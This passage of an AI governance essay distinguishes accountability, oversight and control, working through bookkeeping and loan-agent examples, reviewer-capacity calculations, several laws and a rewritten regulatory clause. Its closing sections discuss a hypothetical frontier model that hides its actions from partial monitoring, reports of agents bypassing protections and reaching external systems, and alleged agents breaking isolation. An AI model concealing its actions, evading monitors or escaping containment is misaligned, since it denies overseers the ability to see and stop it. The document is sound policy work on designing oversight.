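Limits set in advance also cannot undo an action that they failed to prevent. Once an agent has sent a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, revising the agenda helps only with later manuscripts. Baum and colleagues therefore want to combine the agenda with reactive oversight. The bookkeeping firm could have required approval whenever an exchange rate moved by more than 5 per cent in a day, but only if somebody had anticipated the need for such a rule.

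Organisations can also write agendas and inspection reports without reading them properly, which Baum and colleagues call "oversight theatre". They conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if people cannot adequately express, inspect and revise its limits. They think people probably cannot do this adequately with current systems. IMDA is more permissive and lets each organisation decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

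### Who answers when the limits were wrong

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's manager had set sensible limits, but nobody could have foreseen the faulty exchange rate. Baum and colleagues argue that the manager must still answer to the clients. They call this "strict moral answerability", a duty to explain that does not depend on fault. The manager was able to take precautions against wrong payments, even if not against this particular cause.

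Answering is not the same as accepting blame. The manager might justify the limits by showing that they were reasonable, or admit that they were inadequate but show that the mistake was excusable. Blame becomes appropriate only if neither explanation succeeds. The account distinguishes three situations:

| What happened | Who must answer | Is blame appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| The limits were reasonable, but harm occurred anyway | The person who set them | No |
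| That person set the limits or inspected the results carelessly | The same person | Yes, without a good excuse |
| The limits were reasonable, but the system failed to apply them | The provider | It depends on the provider's explanation |

More than one party may be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that a larger share of responsibility for the provider means a smaller one for the manager. They consider it easier to handle several responsible parties than a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible. But the manager and the provider could each give the clients an explanation that blames the other, and the clients would need someone with access to both companies' records to check those explanations.

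This duty meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because the clients may demand reasons and the manager must give them. But it does not create a forum that can enforce the demand. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that affected people also need recognised standing and the resources to pursue a complaint.

Their account also leaves out agents that negotiate with one another, groups of people who share oversight, and cases in which an institution sets the limits, so it needs to be extended to cover many of the organisations that use Singapore's framework. If company policy dictates the limits a manager writes, it would be unfair for the manager alone to have to defend them. Whoever wrote the policy should have to answer for them too.

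Under EU law, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, deployers might have a reason to set fewer limits.

### Autonomy as a legal defence

AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil cases against defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore cannot avoid liability for an agent's decision by arguing that nobody at the company made it.

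The law removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or claim that someone else was at fault. If the bookkeeping firm were in California, it could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. It could still blame the company that supplied the exchange rate, and that company could reply that the firm should have capped the payments.

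The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission (ICO), has taken a similar position. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said on 8 October 2026 that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, explains in *AI agents* that the enquiries followed reports of agents bypassing protections and reaching external systems. The ICO had not found anyone in breach, and its enquiries were continuing.

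An earlier report, the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, rejected the idea of treating agents as legal entities and anticipated that organisations might try to blame agents for errors. It is less clear which organisation is responsible. Under data protection law, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, while a "processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. The ICO lists as a new risk the difficulty of assigning these roles along an agent's supply chain. A business may be the controller in law because it chose the agent's task, even if only the supplier can see or change how the agent handles the data.

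In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, a consultant's guide, Heaton (2026) advises businesses that they are responsible, and that the company that built the tool mostly is not. This is prudent advice for a business deciding whether to use an agent, but it should not reassure developers, because the ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop as well as those they deploy.

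*UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator asked for evidence on six themes, including security, record-keeping and who counts as a controller. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The code could clarify who must protect personal data, but much of the harm agents can do, including most wrong payments, falls under other laws.

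#### The remaining gaps

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) says that important gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. The bookkeeping case shows how such a gap could arise. The firm is the obvious company for the clients to sue because they have a contract with it. They have no contract with the model's developer and would probably have to prove the developer negligent. The developer could argue that it could not have foreseen a faulty currency tool or the firm's decision to let the agent pay without approval.

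Purely financial losses are also harder to recover. California courts generally restrict negligence claims for them, and the EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover them. If the firm compensates its clients, it may try to recover the money from its suppliers, but its contracts with them may limit what they owe. If the firm cannot pay, the clients may bear the loss, even if the developer could have made the model check an implausible exchange rate before using it.

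## Proposals for separating the three terms

Researchers have proposed several stricter definitions of accountability, oversight and control, which are easier to compare using a single example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes an AI agent that manages existing loans for a finance company. The agent reads each customer's repayment history, drafts reminders and proposes new repayment terms. It can also propose freezing accounts it rates as risky or referring them to debt collectors. A human reviewer approves or rejects about 300 proposals a day.

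In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each proposal. The company could still state in its policy that it "ensures appropriate human oversight".

The reviewer is also unlikely to notice that the agent proposes harsher action against women than against men who pose the same risk. The company holds no record of customers' gender, but the agent infers it from names and addresses. Darapaneni and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated log of 6,000 accounts, into which they had deliberately built the bias. At equal risk, the agent proposed adverse action about 6 percentage points more often for customers it classed as women. It misclassified the gender of 902 customers, 314 of whom drew adverse action, so the bias could also harm men it mistook for women.

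### Control before and during use, oversight afterwards

Manheim and Homewood worry that laws will require "human oversight" without anyone being able to check what it means. They group oversight and control together as "supervision", then separate them by timing and by level:

- **Control** is operational. It takes place before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. A programmed spending limit is control, and so is a person who must approve each decision.
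- **Oversight** takes place after the event, or at the level of policy and governance. It aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to prevent the next one.

On Verdiesen's grid for autonomous weapons, control would cover only what engineers and operators do before and during use. Everything else would be oversight.

Manheim and Homewood divide oversight further. In active oversight, people examine the system themselves, for example by attacking it before launch to find its weaknesses. In passive oversight, they step in only when something prompts them, such as an alert about an unusual output. Oversight also has different purposes:

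- Preventive oversight finds a problem before it causes harm.
- Remedial oversight corrects the harm or compensates for it, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment or a customer appeals to a human.
- Non-reactive and anticipatory oversight looks beyond the case at hand. Accident reports help other firms to avoid the same failure, and the threat of liability encourages managers to take precautions.

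Preventive oversight needs control to work. An alert about a wrongful freeze protects the customer only if somebody can block the freeze in time, so a law that requires oversight alone cannot guarantee prevention.

#### Documenting and measuring supervision

Manheim and Homewood argue that an organisation must make a case that its supervision is sufficient, and that mentioning a human in the loop is not enough. They provide a form with seven fields for each method of supervision. For the loan reviewer, it might look like this:

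| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Name of the method | Review of the agent's proposals |
| Timing and type | During use; human control |
| Risks it reduces | Wrongful freezes and referrals to debt collectors |
| Human involvement | One employee approves or rejects each proposal |
| Conditions for it to work | Enough time, the customer's file and the agent's reasons |
| Ways it can fail | Automatic approval under time pressure; patterns that no single case reveals |
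| Plan for reviewing it | A monthly test with planted errors |

The field for conditions is the most useful, because the company would have to explain how 96 seconds can be enough. However, the form has no field for the reviewer's name or for anyone who must answer if the review fails.

Manheim and Homewood also adapt a scale from Microsoft to show how mature an organisation's supervision is:

1. The team has not defined the risks, does not measure its supervision and publishes nothing about it.
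2. It publicises some measures, but they leave important risks uncovered.
3. It publicly and correctly matches risks to methods, but has no complete process for monitoring all the important risks.
4. It publishes suitable measures for the risks it has identified, but only for some stages of the system's life, or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. It covers all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems. It publishes its measures before even internal use, and watches for new risks.

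The scale gives considerable weight to publication. A lender that prevented every wrongful freeze but published nothing could not reach level 3. Publication helps regulators and customers, but the levels do not directly measure how many failures the supervision catches.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: the share of failures that supervision covers (coverage), the share of those that people notice (detection), and the share of the noticed failures that they correct (remediation).

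Coverage depends on time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple test for whether a reviewer can keep up:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time a proper review of one output takes, and C is the total time available. Suppose a proper review of a loan proposal takes 3.2 minutes, twice the 96 seconds available for each. Reviewing all 300 proposals would then take 960 minutes, but the reviewer has 480, so coverage is 0.5.

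If the reviewer notices 80 per cent of the errors in the proposals they examine properly, and corrects 90 per cent of those, the result is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

Of 100 wrongful proposals, the reviewer would correct 36 and let 64 through. A second reviewer would raise coverage to 1 and the share corrected to 0.72. Telling the first reviewer to work faster would also nominally raise coverage to 1, but if detection then fell to 0.4, the share corrected would still be 0.36. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence of this effect from patent offices. When a promotion reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

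The measure treats all failures as equally serious and ignores false alarms. It also needs a separate calculation for each kind of failure. A reviewer who sees one case at a time may detect almost none of the gender bias, so the result for that failure would be close to zero even with ten reviewers.

### Whether stopping a system counts as oversight

Manheim and Homewood's definitions depend on where the system ends. They give the example of a factory where machines make a product and an inspector rejects faulty items. If the manager regards the machines and the inspector as one system, the inspector is a human in the loop and exercises control. If the manager regards only the machines as the system, the inspector does the same work but provides oversight from outside the system. Baum and Laux accept a similar limit to their distinction between gates and switches, because it depends on which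 process is under discussion.

Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to managers, as long as they document it. That is reasonable within a factory, but it would cause trouble in a law. If the law imposed stricter duties for control than for oversight, the finance company could lighten its duties by saying that its reviewer stood outside the agent, even though the reviewer's powers had not changed.

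Oversight and control also overlap. Manheim and Homewood place real-time human involvement under control, but their "active oversight" includes people who watch a running system and intervene. They explain that active oversight triggers control. The distinction is coherent, but the same person may do both within a second.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, take the opposite view. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks. Stopping the system is therefore part of oversight. The framework came out of a research seminar in 2025 and has at least three layers, which its authors illustrate with hospital software:

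- **Real-time oversight:** a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report about one patient.
- **Systemic oversight:** a designer notices that the model has become less accurate over many cases and retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight:** a compliance officer uses reports from patients to require retraining.

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To monitor a system, people need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and an option that works in the circumstances. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between the two designated overseers. They also applied the template to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

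This approach fits Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which also treats the power to stop a system as part of "human oversight". The approach's emphasis on results is a good answer to companies that count any employee with a screen as an overseer. Its disadvantage is that readers may infer from the word "oversight" that someone can intervene, even when the text gives nobody that power. Manheim and Homewood's approach makes that mistake less likely.

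It is safest for a drafter to state what the reviewer can do, without relying on either definition. A reviewer who can block a freeze has control over that decision, whether the company calls the work control or oversight. The wording "the reviewer can block a freeze" means the same to supporters of both proposals.

### Defining accountability

Manheim and Homewood say only that oversight can help to achieve accountability, which they leave outside their proposal. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) build on Bovens's definition and name three conditions for accountability: both sides must recognise the forum's authority, the forum must be able to question the accountable party, and the relation must limit that party's power. These conditions rule out accountability to oneself alone.

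They then describe the relation by seven features. Applied to a customer whose account the finance company has frozen, the features might be:

| Feature | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Managing loans with AI |
| Range | About what? | The decision to freeze the account |
| Agent | Who? | The finance company |
| Forum | To whom? | The customer and the financial regulator |
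| Standard | According to what? | Lending and equality law |
| Process | How? | A complaint, followed by an explanation |
| Implications | What follows? | A reversal, compensation or a fine |

"Agent" here means the accountable party, not the AI agent. The standard usefully adds to the three questions about seeing, stopping and answering. Without a standard, the company could explain the freeze at length and the regulator would still have no basis for deciding whether the explanation was good enough.

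Novelli and colleagues also identify four goals for accountability. Compliance binds the company to legal and ethical standards. Reporting gives the forum the information it needs, oversight lets the forum examine the company's conduct, and enforcement determines the consequences. Policymakers often emphasise some goals over others. Before a failure, they tend to concentrate on standards and preliminary checks, while explanations and penalties matter more afterwards. A law presented as ensuring "accountability" might therefore provide only a checklist to complete before launch.

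In this scheme oversight is part of accountability, which creates another conflict. A regulator who examines the company's conduct is overseeing the company. The loan reviewer is overseeing the agent, and may never see how managers set the workload. Novelli and colleagues cover both kinds when they apply their scheme to AI, because they cite Article 14 as an example of oversight. The three proposals would classify some common actions differently:

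| Action | Manheim and Homewood | Gaube and colleagues | Novelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer blocks a wrongful freeze | Control, or active oversight that triggers it | Real-time oversight | Oversight, as a goal of accountability |
| An engineer retrains the agent after a month of errors | New control that results from oversight | Systemic oversight | No separate category |
| A court orders the company to pay compensation | Regulatory oversight | Outside the three layers | Enforcement, as a goal of accountability |

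### Matching accountability to control

These definitions do not settle who should answer for a failure. In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston propose that people who have control should be held accountable. They define control as influence over a system and enough understanding to predict what it will do. They reason that control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so.

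When accountability and control do not match, harm becomes more likely. A reviewer who is accountable but lacks control may want to prevent a wrongful freeze and be unable to, while a manager who has control but is not accountable has less reason to prevent it. Both problems arise if the manager passes the blame to the reviewer.

Grote and colleagues allocate accountability according to how far a system learns and acts by itself:

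| System | Who controls the results? | Who should answer for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and explainable | Users, if they make the final decision | Users |
| Complex, but no longer learning | Developers in part, by setting conditions for its use; users at most in part | Developers |
| Complex and still learning from new data | Developers in part, by testing, monitoring and limiting it; users not at all | Developers, or their senior management if the developers have too little control |

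For example, developers who had trained a face recognition system only on well-lit photographs could restrict it to such photographs. They would still not understand everything the system did, but it could surprise them in fewer situations.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a more practical test of control than asking who makes the final decision. Before an incident, an organisation should check that the person has authority to halt the action, access to the relevant information, tools to change the outcome and time to use them. The finance company might argue that the loan reviewer controls the results because the reviewer makes the final decision on each proposal, but the reviewer lacks at least the time. The company should either move the responsibility to whoever already has these means or give the reviewer the missing ones.

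Grote and colleagues propose a theory and leave testing it to future research. The theory relies on developers and users negotiating a fair division, although they acknowledge that the more powerful party often gets the better deal. A small lender, for example, may have little influence over the company that supplies its model.

The principle that people answer only for what they control could also give companies an excuse, since a company could reduce its accountability by buying a system that nobody understands. Darapaneni and colleagues reject that conclusion. They argue that under EU and Indian data protection law, the finance company remains accountable even when a reviewer has approved the freeze. They would treat the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the company designed its oversight badly. They present this as their own position, because no court has yet divided responsibility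 between a company that uses an agent and the employee who reviews it.

Each position is right about a different party. It is unfair to blame an individual for something they could not prevent, so individuals should be accountable only for what they could control. The company chose to use the agent and set the reviewer's workload, so it should answer for the results even if it did not understand how the agent produced them. Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in proposing a duty to explain regardless of fault.

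### Whether vague terms help states to agree

A diplomat might object that precise terms would make agreements impossible. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted the phrase "control and human judgement" with the support of governments that interpret it differently. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) found that "human control" also gave newly formed communities concerned with AI agents a common starting point, but its practical meaning differed sharply according to each community's role.

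A vague term can therefore help people begin a discussion. However, the study found no movement towards a shared meaning in that early period. Novelli and colleagues argue that a vague definition of accountability hides the trade-offs between political choices and can make coordination harder where there are few rules. They don't measure this effect, but the weapons talks are consistent with it, because the agreed phrase did not settle whether governments had to change anything.

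States can keep some flexibility without merging accountability, oversight and control. A treaty could require each government to specify who can stop a weapon, how, and who is accountable if that person fails. Governments could give different answers, and some might say that nobody can stop the weapon after launch, but other states would at least know this. If governments refuse to answer at all, precise wording is not the cause of their disagreement. They may still prefer a vague agreement to none, in which case the text should set a date for settling the details.

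### The clause rewritten

Suppose a financial regulator requires lenders to "ensure appropriate human oversight" of AI agents. For agents that manage loans, it could replace those words with three duties:

> **Seeing.** A named reviewer examines every proposal to freeze an account or refer it to debt collectors before the proposal takes effect. The lender sends the reviewer no more than 150 proposals a day, each with the customer's file and the agent's reasons, and any others must wait. Every month, a named analyst uses the agent's complete logs to compare its proposals for customers who pose the same risk. If either person misses a check, the lender may not act on further proposals of this kind until that person has completed it. **Stopping.** The reviewer can reject any proposal and can suspend the agent without a manager's permission. The lender provides a switch that works within one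 minute, tests it every month and may not penalise the reviewer for using it in good faith. If the switch fails a test, the named head of operations must take the agent out of service until it works. **Answering.** A named executive answers to the regulator for the agent's decisions and the reviewer's workload, and keeps the records that explain them. The regulator can question the executive, fine the lender and bar the executive from similar posts. A customer can demand reasons and a new decision from an employee who took no part in the first one. The lender must compensate customers for wrongful freezes.

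*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the number of reviews assigned to each reviewer. In this example the limit is 150 a day, because the reviewer has 480 minutes and each review takes 3.2 minutes. When the work exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends reserving human review for serious or irreversible actions. If 100 of the 300 daily proposals are for freezes or referrals, reviewing them takes 320 minutes. The remaining 160 minutes are enough to check a sample of 50 reminders and other routine proposals.

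The analyst's comparison can reveal the gender bias, which the reviewer would not find even with extra time. The analyst compares customers who pose the same risk because a difference in the overall figures could have another cause. Darapaneni and colleagues would also address the bias earlier, by preventing the agent from inferring gender. The lender could remove names from the information the agent uses to assess an account.

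A regulator would still need to check that reviewers were actually reviewing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking response times and rejection rates, as Singapore's framework does, and planting errors that are blocked before they can affect anyone. If approvals are only a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the lender claims in its policy.

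A legal text cannot give reviewers everything they need. According to research cited in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an overseer needs the power to change outcomes, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions to be effective. The clause provides the power and access, but it can only encourage self-control and suitable intentions, by limiting the reviewer's workload and protecting the reviewer from reprisals. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for language model applications, adds that effective oversight depends on an organisation's willingness to accept the consequences of an override. A lender could obey the clause and still let the reviewer know that it does not want the agent suspended.

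The clause is also much longer than the original, and its numbers suit only one lender. The regulator could instead require each lender to measure how long a proper review takes and publish its own limit. Lenders would have a reason to underestimate the time, but the planted errors would show if reviewers were working too fast.

### When nobody has control

The rewritten clause is harder to apply to a frontier model. Suppose tests show that a new model sometimes hides what it is doing, and the developer's monitoring catches only some of these attempts. The developer can switch off the model on its own servers but could not reliably stop a copy on someone else's.

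METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods show that these weaknesses are realistic. Manheim and Homewood wrote in 2025 that it was far from clear whether anyone could ever control frontier systems robustly. They also warned that reviewing a model's past behaviour is not enough to prevent a loss of control. Their form is of limited help here, because a developer cannot list a risk that nobody has thought of.

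The developer could fill in only part of the clause:

| Duty | Named holder | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The head of monitoring | Tools that miss some concealed behaviour |
| Stopping | The engineer on duty | A switch that works only on the developer's own servers |
| Answering | The chief executive | Records, which may omit what the model concealed |

Returning to the phrase "appropriate human oversight" would hide the gaps and lead readers to assume they had protection that does not exist. Naming the head of monitoring without disclosing the weakness of the tools would be no better, because that person would become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

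The text should therefore say that control is missing and specify for which failures. This gives the regulator a reason to impose other requirements. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is not achievable, but there are several possibilities. The regulator could limit the model to tasks whose results people can check and reverse, or require the developer to run it in isolation from other systems. It could also prohibit deployment. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight and control cannot settle whether a system should be deployed at all, so a text needs a separate rule for that decision. For this model, the rule might read:

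> The developer cannot reliably detect this model's attempts to conceal its actions, or stop a copy outside the developer's own servers. No employee is accountable for failing to do either. The developer may not release the model or connect it to outside systems until an independent evaluator confirms that the developer can do both. Until then, the developer may run the model only in an isolated test environment that the evaluator has approved. The chief executive is accountable to the regulator for keeping to these limits. The regulator can fine the developer and order it to shut the model down.

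The admission in the first sentence does not excuse the company. Although the company does not control all of the model's behaviour, it controls whether to run it, and the chief executive must answer for that decision.

Such a rule could discourage developers from looking for failures, since finding one might delay a profitable release. The regulator can reduce this problem by placing the burden of proof on the developer. A model that nobody has tested for concealment would then face the same restrictions as one that failed the test.

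Isolation may also fail, as it allegedly did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The evaluator would therefore have to test the isolation as well as the model. If the developer could not contain the model reliably, the regulator should not allow the developer to run it at all.
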